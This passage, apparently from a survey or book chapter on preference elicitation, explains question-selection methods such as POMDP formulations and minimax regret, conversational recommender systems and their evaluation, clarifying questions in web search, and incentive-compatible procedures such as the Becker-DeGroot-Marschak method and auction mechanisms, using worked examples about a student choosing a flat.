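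The program also made some poor recommendations that don't show up in the averages. At the loose threshold, the worst loss was 0.28, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. Expected loss is an average over the preferences a woman might have, so it can be low even when the actual loss for a woman with unusual preferences is high. After two or three questions, a recommendation is still based largely on the answers of about 40 other women. That may be acceptable for choosing a flat, but a doctor using such a program would need to tell the patient how much the recommendation depends on other women's answers.

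### Questions that pay off only together

Chajewska and colleagues value each question as if it were the last one, because considering every possible sequence takes too much computation. Craig Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) shows how this can fail, using an abstract example that we can adapt to housing. Six districts form a ring around a city. The student would love two neighbouring districts, with a utility between 0.9 and 1 for each, and would dislike the other four, with a utility below 0.1 for each. The program does not know which two she likes, and the six possible pairs are equally likely. It can enter her for one of six housing schemes, each of which places people at random in one of two neighbouring districts. It can also book her a room in a hall of residence, which has a utility of about 0.75 for her.

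Without any information, the hall is the best choice. Suppose the program asks about the first district and she says she loves it. Her other favourite could be either neighbouring district, so each of the two matching schemes has an even chance of having the right pair. Its expected utility is 0.725, which is still lower than the hall's. If she says she dislikes the first district, the schemes' expected utility is lower still. No single answer can change the recommendation, so each question has a value of zero and the program asks nothing.

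Two or three questions in a row would identify her pair and raise her utility by 0.20, to about 0.95. Boutilier's version subtracts 0.02 for each question, at most 0.06 in total, so the questions are well worth asking.

To find such sequences, Boutilier treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model for making a series of decisions when something important is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the program can either make its final choice or ask a question, and it takes whichever has the higher value:

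V(P) = max { EU*(P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ Pr(r | q, P) · V(Pᵣ) ] }

P stands for the program's current beliefs, and Pᵣ for its beliefs after answer r. c(q) measures the time and mental effort of answering question q, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Unlike the earlier formula, this one has V on both sides, so the value of asking now includes the value of any questions the answer makes worthwhile later.

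The formula also determines when the program stops, which is when no question, or series of questions, is worth the effort of answering. For the three flats, "o1 or o4?" is worth asking if the student's effort counts for less than about 0.10. If she says o1, there is nothing left to learn. If she says o4, asking "o4 or o6?" is worth another 0.01. If the effort counts for 0.03 per question, the program should therefore ask only the first.

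Solving the full problem is hard because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and questions. Boutilier's program calculated an approximate solution in advance, which took over three hours for a problem with only four outcomes. It could then choose each question in a fraction of a second. But the approximation was so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

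The cost c(q) is also hard to estimate, and Boutilier assigned it by hand. Researchers can measure one such cost, the chance that a person doesn't answer. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, multiply the information expected from a question by the probability of getting a response. Choosing from ten products reveals more than choosing from three, but more people may skip the longer question. Their program counts how often people answer questions of each length and adjusts as it goes. They tested it only in simulations, and it estimates the preferences of a population, not of one person.

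Their program also learns nothing about preferences from a skipped question, though a single user's skip could be informative. She may not care about furniture, for example, in which case the assistant should stop asking about it.

### Minimax regret

All of these calculations need a prior, and a program often has no record of similar people to learn one from. Treating every weight as equally likely is convenient but still an assumption. Minimax regret needs no prior because it considers only the worst case. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006) proposes this rule for when the program knows only part of a person's utility function.

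*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) defines it in three steps. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far.

Pairwise regret: R(x, x′) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

Maximum regret: MR(x) = max over x′ of R(x, x′)

Minimax regret: MMR = min over x of MR(x)

The first line gives the most that the person could lose by getting x instead of x′. The second line gives the largest such loss across all alternatives to x. The program then recommends the option for which this largest loss is smallest. If that loss is 0.06 and her answers were correct, no other option can be better for her by more than 0.06, whatever her true utilities are.

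For the three flats, the worst case always lies at one end of the range of weights. If only rent matters (w = 1), o1 has a utility of 1 and o4 only 0.5, so choosing o4 could leave the student 0.5 worse off. If only distance matters (w = 0), o6 has a utility of 1 and o1 only 0.5.

| Flat | Maximum regret before any question | After she chooses o1 over o4 | After she chooses o4 over o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
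| o1 | **0.50** | **0** | 0.50 |
| o4 | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| o6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | **0.06** |

One answer cuts the minimax regret from 0.50 to either 0 or about 0.06. In the second case, the program can stop if the student is willing to risk losing that much. Otherwise, asking "o4 or o6?" brings the regret to 0.

This is the third rule mentioned in the discussion of preference programming. When the student has said only that distance matters more to her than rent, the rule selects o4, whose maximum regret of 0.10 is slightly lower than the 0.125 for o6. The rule of highest guaranteed utility also selected o4.

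The two cautious rules sometimes disagree. After the student chooses o4 over o1, o4 still has the highest guaranteed utility, at 0.72 against 0.67 for o6, but minimax regret favours o6. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider guaranteed utility too conservative because it penalises an option for doing badly even where nothing else would do much better. For example, o6 has its lowest utility at w = 4/9, where the best alternative would give the student only 0.06 more.

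How soon a program stops asking questions depends on whether it uses the average or the worst-case loss. Suppose the student says "o4" and the threshold is 0.05. If all remaining weights are equally likely, the expected loss from recommending o6 is now about 0.01, so the method of Chajewska and colleagues stops. The worst-case regret is 0.06, so a program using minimax regret asks another question. The extra question protects the student if the prior is wrong but otherwise wastes her time.

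Braziunas and Boutilier compare the recommended option with the alternative that would cause the most regret, then ask about whatever could most reduce the gap between them. They tested this on a database of 186 rental apartments with eight attributes, and on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 61 billion possible combinations. For the cars, minimax regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Questions about a few attributes at a time produced most of the reduction, but reaching zero regret also required some comparisons of complete options.

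The answers came from simulated users. Forty questions is not many for a problem of that size, but it is a lot for a person to answer, and nearly twice the average in the longer version of Zou and colleagues' shopping test. Simple comparisons worked well for the first ten or so questions in the car and apartment tests, so stopping there would still have been useful.

### Handling wrong answers

The methods of Chajewska and colleagues and of Braziunas and Boutilier treat each answer as a hard constraint. If the student says "o1", the methods permanently rule out every weight below 4/9. Suppose her true weight is 0.35, so that o4 is best for her, but she clicks on o1 by mistake. The program then computes a maximum regret of zero, recommends o1 and stops without asking anything that would reveal the error. She loses 0.085 in utility.

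A second answer can expose a mistake. If she chooses o1 over o4 and later o6 over o1, the first answer requires a weight above 0.44 and the second a weight below 0.40. No weight fits both, so the program can detect the inconsistency but can't determine which answer to drop.

A noise model allows for errors from the start. Boutilier gives every question a fixed chance of a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no", and uses 3% for both in his examples. People made more mistakes than that in Zou and colleagues' shopping test, so suppose a rate of 10% for the student. If all weights are equally likely at first and she chooses o1 over o4, Bayes' rule gives

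Pr(w > 4/9 | "o1") = (5/9 × 0.9) / (5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92

The answer raises the probability from 56% to 92% and leaves an 8% chance that her weight is lower. If she then chooses o6 over o1, the probability falls back to 58%. The two answers almost cancel out, and the program can continue without identifying which one was a mistake.

Errors also make questions less valuable. With a 10% error rate, "o1 or o4?" is worth about 0.07 instead of 0.10, so if the student's effort in answering is valued at 0.08, the question is worth asking only if she answers reliably. The program also needs more answers to reach the same certainty, so allowing for errors tends to make a questionnaire longer unless a less certain recommendation is acceptable.

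A fixed error rate is a simplification, because people make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. A student with a weight of 0.9 will hardly ever choose o4 over o1, while one with a weight of 0.43 might choose either. The most likely mistakes are therefore also the least harmful. With a weight of 0.43, taking o1 instead of o4 leaves the student only about 0.01 worse off.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

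These noise models also assume that errors are independent. Chajewska and Koller, for example, treat a recorded utility as the true one plus random noise that averages zero. On that assumption, more questions always help. If the student chooses o1 over o4 twice, and each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the second answer raises the probability that her weight is above 4/9 from 92% to 99%.

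Now suppose the question itself causes the errors by misleading the same 10% of students every time. The second answer then adds nothing, and the correct probability is still 92%. A program that assumes independent errors will report 99%, and repeating the question will make its estimates more confident but no more accurate.

The effects psychologists found are closer to this second case. The reversals in the casino experiment ran mostly in one direction, whereas random slips would have produced a more even mixture. The prominence effect also pushes answers in one direction. If distance matters most to the student, she may give it too much weight whenever she chooses between two flats, and a program that asks only for choices will keep underestimating the weight on rent.

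Chajewska and colleagues note that the result of a standard gamble depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. An adaptive questionnaire may make this worse, because each person's answers determine the order of her questions. If two students with the same tastes answer one early question differently, they could see different questions from then on and end up with different measured weights. Braziunas and Boutilier say that tests with people should examine effects such as framing and question order.

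A program could model an error that all questions of the same kind share. A tenth choice between two flats would then be less informative than a matching question, such as what rent would make o4 as good as o1. If the choices imply a rent weight of 0.35 and the matching answer implies 0.5, the program should widen its range of plausible weights to include both. It could also show the student the disagreement, because the best flat is o4 at 0.35 and o1 at 0.5.

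## Recommenders that hold a dialogue, 2000 to 2023

In a conversational recommender, either the program or the user can choose the topic, whereas a questionnaire program always chooses it and a critiquing system leaves the choice to the user. Jannach and colleagues define a conversational recommender as software that helps people find suitable items "through a multi-turn dialogue", whether they speak, type or click on buttons. They trace the idea to the late 1970s, when Rich imagined a computerised librarian that would ask readers about their personality and tastes. Programs that could hold such a conversation aloud and remember it in later sessions arrived in the early 2000s.

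### The Adaptive Place Advisor

Thompson, Göker and Langley (2004), in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*, described the Adaptive Place Advisor, a spoken program that helped people choose among about 1,900 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. It knew seven attributes of each restaurant, including cuisine, price, location and parking. Its next move depended on how many restaurants fitted the conversation so far:

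- If more than three fitted, it asked about another attribute.
- If none fitted, it offered to drop a requirement.
- If one to three fitted, it proposed them one at a time.

Users did not have to answer the question they were asked. In the paper's example, a diner who wants a cheap Indian meal is asked about parking and replies that she doesn't care, as long as the restaurant is in Palo Alto. No restaurant fits, so the program offers to search at any price, but she decides to have Chinese food instead.

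The program also kept a record of each user's habits, which it used to rank the restaurants that met her stated requirements:

score = R × Σ wⱼP(vⱼ)

R is the share of times she accepted this restaurant when the program proposed it. wⱼ is the weight on attribute j, and P(vⱼ) is the estimated probability that she wants what the restaurant offers on that attribute. The program initially treated every restaurant as if she had accepted it nine times out of ten.

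Suppose only cuisine and price count, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The diner's recorded probabilities are 0.5 for Italian food, 0.3 for Chinese, 0.7 for cheap restaurants and 0.2 for mid-priced ones. A cheap Chinese restaurant then scores 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.41, and a mid-priced Italian one scores 0.34. The diner would have to reject the Chinese restaurant three times before the Italian one overtook it. Thompson and colleagues accepted this slowness because they did not want the program to rule out restaurants too early. A rejection lowered only R and left the probability for Chinese food unchanged, since the diner might have asked for it herself.

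The program used the same record to order its questions. It asked first about the attributes that mattered most to the user, even if another question would have shortened the list faster. In Thompson and colleagues' example, a question about parking may rule out many restaurants, but people want to settle on a cuisine and a location first.

To test the record, they had 24 people each use the program about 15 times to find restaurants where they might really eat. The program learned from each conversation with 13 of these people, but not from those with the other 11.

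| Average per conversation | Learning, first to last | No learning, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 8.7 to 5.5 | 7.6 to 10.3 |
| Seconds | 181 to 96 | 132 to 152 |

The two trends differed significantly on both measures, partly because the second group got slower. The learning group also started slower, so it had more room to improve.

The record saved people effort, but the study did not show that it led them to better restaurants. Over time, users in the learning group accepted the first suggestion about as often as before, while users in the other group accepted it less often. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people in the other group may have become less satisfied with the suggestions and explored more. But neither the difference between the two trends nor the difference between the groups' answers to a questionnaire afterwards was significant. The program also failed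 to recognise 28% of what people said and misunderstood another 7%, most often by adding requirements that the user had not stated. In a spoken system, a user's answer may therefore seem inconsistent because the program misunderstood it.

### Questions for new users

The Place Advisor needed several conversations to learn a person's habits. *Towards Conversational Recommender Systems* (Christakopoulou, Radlinski and Hofmann, 2016) examined what to ask a new user, and treated this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to choose between playing the best one so far and trying the others. Similarly, a program can ask a new diner about a restaurant she will probably like, or about one where her answer would be more informative. Other people's ratings show which restaurants tend to appeal to the same diners, so one answer changes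 the program's estimates for many restaurants.

Bandit methods explore by sometimes trying options whose appeal to the user is uncertain. In Thompson sampling, for example, the program picks a possible set of user tastes at random, weighted by how likely each set currently seems, and acts as if it were correct. Such exploration may not be necessary. Lei, He and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation-Action-Reflection*, cite earlier work in which a program that always proposed the option it currently ranked highest, and learned from each rejection, did at least as well as popular bandit methods.

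### Learning when to ask and when to recommend

Lei and colleagues trained a program called EAR to decide at every turn whether to ask another question or make a recommendation. The decision depends on the state of the conversation, which has four parts:

- the entropy of each attribute among the remaining items, which is highest when the attribute divides them evenly
- how much the user will probably like each attribute, judging by her past choices and her answers so far
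- the result of each earlier turn, recorded as −1 for a failed recommendation, 0 for an attribute she did not want and 1 for one she did
- the number of items left, sorted into ten size bands.

Among the seven flats, "furnished" has high entropy because three are furnished and four are not.

The program has one action for each attribute it can ask about and one for recommending a list of ten items. A small neural network gives each action a probability. During training, the program receives these rewards:

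| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts a recommendation | +1 |
| The user says yes to an attribute | +0.1 |
| The user quits | −0.3 |
| Every turn | −0.1 |

A question therefore earns a net reward of zero if the answer is "yes" and −0.1 if it is "no". A discount factor of 0.7 makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the user will quit if the next recommendation fails, and the program estimates a 50% chance that it will succeed. Recommending now has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.25. If the program first asks a question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no, the question has an expected reward of −0.05, and the discount reduces the value of the recommendation that follows. Asking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success to about 64%. Without the discount, 54% would be enough. Most of the improvement needed to justify asking therefore comes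 from the discount, which the researchers set by hand along with the rewards.

EAR first learns to imitate a simple rule of asking about the attribute with the highest entropy and recommending with increasing probability as the list shrinks. It then trains on simulated users and learns to favour actions that lead to higher total rewards. Lei and colleagues tested it on businesses from the review site Yelp and artists from the music site Last.fm, with conversations limited to 15 turns.

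| Method | Yelp: success | Yelp: turns | Last.fm: success | Last.fm: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend every turn, never ask | 27.1% | 12.3 | 20.9% | 13.6 |
| Simple entropy rule | 91.9% | 5.8 | 29.0% | 13.6 |
| EAR | **97.1%** | **4.7** | **42.9%** | **12.5** |

The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference between the two sites. On Last.fm, the program asked yes-or-no questions about one attribute at a time. On Yelp, it listed every attribute in a category, such as alcohol, and let the simulated user tick all that applied. With these menus, even the simple rule succeeded 92% of the time, and the learned policy added only five percentage points.

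EAR also handles rejection differently from the Place Advisor. When a user turns down ten items, EAR retrains its model to give those items lower scores, which affects similar items too. This raised the success rate from 39.3% to 42.9% on Last.fm but made almost no difference on Yelp. If the right item was just outside the top ten, the retraining often pushed it further down.

### Learning from human conversations

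Other researchers trained systems on recorded conversations between people. The best-known collection, ReDial, contains several thousand dialogues in which one crowd worker looks for a film and another recommends some. An "end-to-end" system learns from such dialogues to produce the next reply directly, without a list of attributes to ask about. It can therefore handle free text, but it learns to imitate the crowd workers, whether or not they asked useful questions. Gao and colleagues cite an evaluation by Jannach and Manzoor in which people judged the replies of such systems, and call the results "not ideal".

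The instructions to crowd workers also shape what a system can learn. ReDial required them to mention at least four films per conversation, which encourages people to trade titles instead of discussing what they like. In *Coached Conversational Preference Elicitation* (2019), Radlinski, Balog and colleagues wanted to learn how people describe their tastes when nobody suggests the words, so they had human agents play a digital assistant, typing questions that a synthetic voice read aloud. The agents asked what sort of films a person liked, then asked them to name one film they had liked and one they had disliked, and to explain why.

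People mentioned a genre in 95% of the 502 conversations analysed, but mentioned an actor, director or other person in only 33%. When they explained their preferences, they talked mostly about the story, plot, characters and acting. One person said a film "didn't have unnecessary action scenes". They named 643 different films, and no more than 18 people mentioned any one film.

Genres were so common partly because the script's first question almost invites one. That doesn't explain why so few people mentioned actors or directors, which film databases record in detail. The researchers also removed conversations in which people gave only one-word answers, so the collection may make people seem more articulate than they are. Even so, a program that can ask only about database fields would miss much of what these people cared about. Similarly, a student looking for a flat might want one that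 "feels like home".

### What simulated users leave out

EAR's 97% success rate depends on how its simulated users worked. Lei and colleagues created one for each visit or listen in the records. They treated the item the person had chosen as the only right answer, and all its attributes as things the person wanted. The simulated user began by naming one of these attributes, answered every question truthfully based on the item's attributes, and stayed for up to 15 turns.

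Suppose the records show that a student rented o4 because it was close to the university. The simulated student would say yes to "Do you want a studio?", although the real one had no preference about the type of flat. The simulated student would also reject o6, even if the real one would have been happy there. The simulation can therefore make questions look more useful than they are and count good recommendations as failures.

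Real people also give wrong answers. At the 12% error rate in Zou and colleagues' shopping test, about 40% of four-question conversations would contain at least one, if errors are independent. Lei and colleagues used fixed templates instead of real language, and describe their results as an upper bound for real applications because the templates leave out errors in understanding.

Counting turns also understates the user's effort. EAR's Yelp menus divided 590 attributes into 29 categories, about 20 per category. A person answering three questions could therefore have to read around 60 options, but the program would receive the same penalty as for three yes-or-no questions.

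A preset profile also assumes that the user knows what she wants from the start. Jannach and colleagues point out that people may form their preferences during the conversation, as they find out what is available. Testing with a simulated user whose preferences are fixed in advance cannot show whether a question helps someone think or pushes her towards a preference she did not have.

Jannach (2022), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, argues that only studies with people can reliably measure the user's experience. When someone abandons a conversation, the program may have misunderstood her words, misjudged what she was trying to do, or made poor suggestions. A simulation that stops at turn 15 cannot show which of these happened. But volunteers in a study may behave differently in an artificial task from someone who needs a flat.

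### Studies with people

Kostric, Balog and Gadiraju (2025), in *Should We Tailor the Talk?*, studied how a program should ask questions. Thirty computer science students used an assistant to find research papers, some on computer science and the others on physics. Each student tried two conversational styles. In one, the assistant sent short, quick messages, asked frequent questions and offered buttons. In the other, it wrote more slowly, explained its suggestions and asked few questions. In a third task, students could switch between the two.

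Students who knew the subject preferred the fast style, because they could state their preferences without sitting through explanations. Those who did not know it preferred the slower style, which also helped them choose better papers. Being able to switch between styles improved performance further. Similarly, the sweater shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study wanted examples or explanations before they could answer some questions.

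The study cannot show which part of the slower style helped, because speed, tone, explanations and the number of questions all changed together. The two subjects also differed in more than familiarity, since the researchers invented the computer science topics but took the physics topics from real master's theses.

Such studies are scarce. Mahmud, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems*, screened 356 records and found only 23 studies that met their criteria. These studies used 71 different measures, so their results are hard to compare. Eighteen of the studies measured satisfaction, and most relied on surveys after the conversation, so they could not identify the question at which a person became bored or confused. The review probably missed some relevant work, because its search required the term "user experience" or "UX". All 23 studies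 date from 2017 or later, so the Place Advisor experiment is not among them.

One study in the review, by Ma and Ziegler, found that the system's suggestions made it seem more useful but also required more mental effort. A satisfaction score alone might not show that trade-off.

Tests on live services are rarer still. *Q&R* (Christakopoulou, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) tested a question-asking recommender on live YouTube traffic, and users opened over 1% more video notifications. A small increase can matter to a service of that size, but it does not show whether users were glad they had watched the videos.

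### Clarifying questions in web search

Search engines have produced much larger records of how people respond to questions. For some searches, Microsoft's Bing showed a question above the results, with two to five answers to click on. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analysed 74.6 million of these cases in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*. They published only relative click rates, so readers cannot tell how often people answered.

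A related data release gives a rough idea. Zamani, Quispe and colleagues (2020), in *MIMICS*, published click data for 414,362 searches from September 2019, each paired with one question that Bing had shown at least ten times. Only 71,188 of these questions, or 17%, received any clicks at all. This is not Bing's overall click rate, because the researchers chose the searches for variety. Also, 95% of the prompts were not really questions and just told people to "select one to refine your search". The release scores clicks on a scale from 0, for none, to 10:

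| Prompt | Searches | Average click score |
|---|---|---|
| Select one to refine your search | 395,134 | 0.93 |
| What do you want to know about …? | 7,136 | 0.58 |
| Which … do you mean? | 7,483 | 0.61 |
| Which … are you looking for? | 3,436 | 1.73 |
| Who are you shopping for? | 101 | 1.96 |
| What are you trying to do? | 188 | 3.38 |

The pattern was similar across the 74.6 million occasions, with differences between prompts of up to 500%. Few people clicked on "What do you want to know about …?", which fits almost any search, although trained annotators rated its wording at 1.94 out of 2. The more successful questions made sense only for certain searches, so some of their advantage may come from the searches rather than the wording.

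People who had typed a full question were also 64% more likely to click than others. Clicks were about twice as common when a search covered one topic with several aspects as when its words had several meanings. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues suggest that when the words have several meanings, one meaning is often much more popular and already appears at the top of the results, so people don't need to answer.

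It is less clear how much the questions helped. The researchers counted a search as unsatisfactory if the person quickly left a result or soon reworded the query. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the question than across Bing as a whole. They caution that the comparison is not fully representative, because Bing showed no question for many searches. People who used the question may also have had searches that were easier to clarify.

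A poor question can fail even when someone is willing to answer it. Annotators judged only 6.4% of the question panels good overall and 86.5% fair, mostly because the answers left out at least one possible meaning. Someone who had that meaning in mind has to ignore the question or click an answer that doesn't fit. *MIMICS* also cites earlier interviews in which people judged the questions by the results they saw after clicking.

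*User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search* (2021) notes that asking users to clarify a search carries a higher risk of dissatisfying them. It proposes a model that uses the search, the results and the clarifying question to predict how much users will engage with the question before the search engine shows it.

Bing's users could ignore a poor question and lose little, because the ordinary results were just below it, but an assistant that waits for an answer before it starts work does not give people that option.

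## Strategic answers: from auctions to recommendation feeds and AI assistants

Most of the methods described so far assume that people try to answer truthfully, even if they sometimes make mistakes or have no settled view. Whether that is reasonable depends on how their answers are used.

The student has no reason to lie to an adviser that serves only her, advises her once and keeps no record of her. Such an adviser recommends whichever of o1, o4 and o6 has the highest utility for the rent weight she reports. Her true weight is 0.35, which makes o4 the best flat for her, so an honest report gets her o4. Any other report gets her either o4 again or a flat she likes less.

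That changes if the system also serves someone else, if she is competing for something scarce, or if her answer will affect how the system treats her later. The letting agent in the first section also works for the landlord, so a tenant who can pay 700 francs may say 600. If most tenants do this, the agent may learn to add 100 francs to every figure and show flats at 800 to a tenant who honestly says 700.

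When people compete for the same options, a false ranking can get someone a better result than an honest one. Suppose a housing office uses the Boston mechanism, named after the city's former system for allocating school places. The office gives each room to the highest-priority student who ranked it first, then uses second choices to assign the rooms that are left. The student likes o4 best, then o6, then o1, but someone with higher priority has also ranked o4 first. If she ranks the rooms honestly, she loses o4, and o6 has already gone to a lower-priority student who ranked it first. She ends up with o1, though she could have had o6 by ranking it first.

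As for later treatment, a landlord who hears this year that o4 is worth 700 francs to her may raise the rent next year.

### A procedure that rewards the truth

A procedure is incentive compatible if telling the truth serves the respondent at least as well as any other answer. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a well-known example in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). The Las Vegas players used a version of it when they named selling prices for their bets and a roulette wheel set the offer.

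It also works for buying. Suppose a second-hand desk is worth 60 francs to the student. She writes down the most she would pay, and a machine then draws a price between 0 and 100 francs, with every price equally likely. If the drawn price is no higher than her figure, she buys the desk at the drawn price. Otherwise she doesn't get it.

The desk is worth 60 francs to her. If she writes 40 and the machine draws 50, she misses the chance to buy it for 10 francs less than that. If she writes 80 and the machine draws 70, she has to pay 10 francs more than it is worth to her. At a price of 30 or 90, writing 40, 60 or 80 leads to the same result. Writing 60 is never worse than writing another figure, and is sometimes better, because her figure decides whether she buys but doesn't affect the price.

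Her expected gain from writing b is (60b − b²/2)/100 francs, which is highest at b = 60. The last column of the table shows what would happen if she had to pay the figure she wrote.

| Figure she writes | Expected gain, paying the drawn price | Expected gain, paying her own figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.50 | **9.00** |
| 40 | 16.00 | 8.00 |
| 60 | **18.00** | 0.00 |
| 80 | 16.00 | −16.00 |

If she had to pay her own figure, she would do best to write half of what the desk is worth to her.

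The incentive to be truthful is weak when the lie is small. Writing 50 instead of 60 costs her only half a franc on average, so someone who finds the rules confusing, or who likes to feel she is bargaining, loses little by understating. The incentive also depends on her believing that the draw is random. And the procedure only removes a reason to lie. It doesn't make people's answers consistent, and the Las Vegas players still gave prices that contradicted their choices.

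### Real stakes in conjoint analysis

In most conjoint studies, respondents choose between imaginary products and their choices have no consequences, so they have little reason to lie but also little to think hard. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, review studies that used incentive alignment, market researchers' term for giving the choices real consequences.

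The most direct way to encourage truthful answers is to draw one of the respondent's questions at random and give her the product she chose, at the stated price. Any question might be the one drawn, so she does best to answer each as if it were. But the researcher then needs a supply of every product in the questionnaire. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) proposes a method that requires only one real product. The researcher estimates from her answers what she would pay for it, then uses that estimate in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (Dong, Ding and Huber, 2010) describes this as hard for the average respondent to understand and proposes an alternative. The researcher uses her answers to predict which product on an undisclosed list she would rank first, and gives her that product.

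To test these methods, researchers predicted what each person would choose in a separate task. These are some of the results that Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list:

| Product | How answers became real | Correct predictions, imaginary stakes | Correct predictions, real stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese dinners | One question drawn | 26% | 48% |
| iPod nano | Estimated price | 17% | 36% |
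| Weekend trips | Predicted favourite | 24% | 41% |
| Smartwatches | One question drawn | 24% | 33% |
| Film streaming, three options | Estimated price | 90% | 89% |

Real stakes improved prediction in nearly every comparison. The streaming study had little room for improvement, and in a camcorder study the gain had disappeared when researchers retested people two weeks later.

Extra attention may explain much of these gains, so they do not mean that people had been lying when the stakes were imaginary. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues note that respondents in ordinary conjoint studies often rush and rely on shortcuts. In the researchers' own experiments, real stakes made people deliberate for longer.

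They also combined real stakes with adaptive questions. In one experiment, 278 people answered questions about pizza menus and then chose one of 16 menus, with a voucher at stake. The researchers predicted 22% of these choices correctly from fixed questions with real stakes, 33% from adaptive questions with imaginary stakes, and 49% from adaptive questions with real stakes. Random guesses would have been correct about 6% of the time.

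In the last of these groups, part of the reward depended on a knockout tournament between menus the respondent had earlier marked as acceptable, so her early answers influenced what she could win. The good predictions suggest that few people exploited this, but other adaptive designs give respondents a clearer reason to lie.

### How adaptive questions can reward a lie

Suppose a researcher asks someone two questions about a pair of headphones that are worth 60 francs to her, then picks one of the questions at random and carries out her answer. The first question is whether she would buy the headphones at 50 francs. If she says yes, the second question uses a price of 75 francs, and if she says no, it uses 25.

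| Strategy | Answer at 50 francs | Next question | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes, gaining 10 | 75 francs: no, gaining 0 | 5.00 |
| Refuse at first | No, gaining 0 | 25 francs: yes, gaining 35 | **17.50** |

Each question by itself gives the respondent no reason to lie, but a false answer to the first one brings a better offer. If the researcher always asked about all three prices, the respondent would do best to tell the truth.

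The researcher can fix this by sealing one of the three prices in an envelope before the interview. Her answers are then used only to work out whether she would buy at that price. If each price is equally likely, telling the truth earns her 15 francs on average, while falsely refusing earns her only 11.67. This does not help a seller who wants to use her answers to set the price, because she still has a reason to refuse falsely.

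Auctions raise the same problem on a larger scale. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items, because a table may be worth more with its chairs. Ten items form 1,023 possible bundles, too many to value one by one. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, tested programs that ask bidders only selected questions. As the number of items grew, the fraction of the full information that the programs needed shrank toward zero.

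If everyone submits all their values at once, an auctioneer can make truthful bidding a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. One way is to charge each winner for the loss that her presence causes the other bidders. Asking for values in stages weakens this guarantee. According to course slides from Duke University, truthful bidding then remains only an ex-post equilibrium. If everyone else is truthful, a bidder will not regret being truthful, even after learning what the others wanted. But truthful bidding may no longer be best if others don't bid truthfully.

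Suppose two lockers are for sale in auctions with rising prices. Each is worth 50 francs to the student and 40 to her neighbour. If both bid honestly, she wins both lockers at 40 francs each and gains 20. But the neighbour may plan to bid on only one locker unless the student bids on both. If she bids only on the other locker, she gets it for almost nothing and gains nearly 50, so she gains more by holding back than by bidding up to her true values. The slides call this "self-enforcing collusion". It works only if the bidders can react to each other during the auctions.

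In *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions*, Kress and Boutilier tried to keep truthful answers a dominant strategy while asking bidders questions in stages. They proved that, for auctions of a single item, only a severely restricted set of designs would work.

### Truthfulness with incomplete answers

Programs that stop asking questions early have a related problem, because they act on a range of possible preferences. This may be unavoidable, since people can be uncomfortable giving precise numbers, as Hyafil and Boutilier note in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2004).

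Even the adviser that serves only the student can give her a reason to lie if its questions are too coarse. Her rent weight is still 0.35, and the adviser asks only whether it is above or below 0.3. If she truthfully says "above", the adviser considers all rent weights from 0.3 to 1 and recommends o1, which has a utility of 0.675 for her. If she lies and says "below", it recommends o6, which has a utility of 0.7375. She prefers o4 to both, but neither answer leads to it.

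To exploit this, she would have to know how the adviser treats each answer, and it would be easier to ask for o4. After her honest answer, the maximum regret of o1 is 0.13, so lying could not get her a flat that is more than 0.13 better for her. Further questions that reduce the regret also reduce what she could gain by lying.

The problem is harder with several people and payments between them. In *Mechanism Design with Partial Revelation* (2007), Hyafil and Boutilier have each person say only which of several broad groups their preferences belong to. They note that a classic result rules out making truth a dominant strategy in this setting, and they show that requiring only that truth be best on average when the others are truthful does not help. They settle for approximate truthfulness and choose the groups to limit both the gain from lying and the loss in the quality of the outcome, with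 worst-case guarantees on both. If the largest possible gain is small, people may not bother to look for a profitable lie.

In *Regret-Based Incremental Partial Revelation Mechanisms*, Hyafil and Boutilier study mechanisms that ask questions in stages and use minimax regret to decide who gets what. They argue that the same questions can reduce uncertainty about both the allocation and the payments. The payments make these mechanisms hard to apply to an ordinary recommender, since a music service cannot charge a listener for the effect of each click on other people.

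### The music-player experiment

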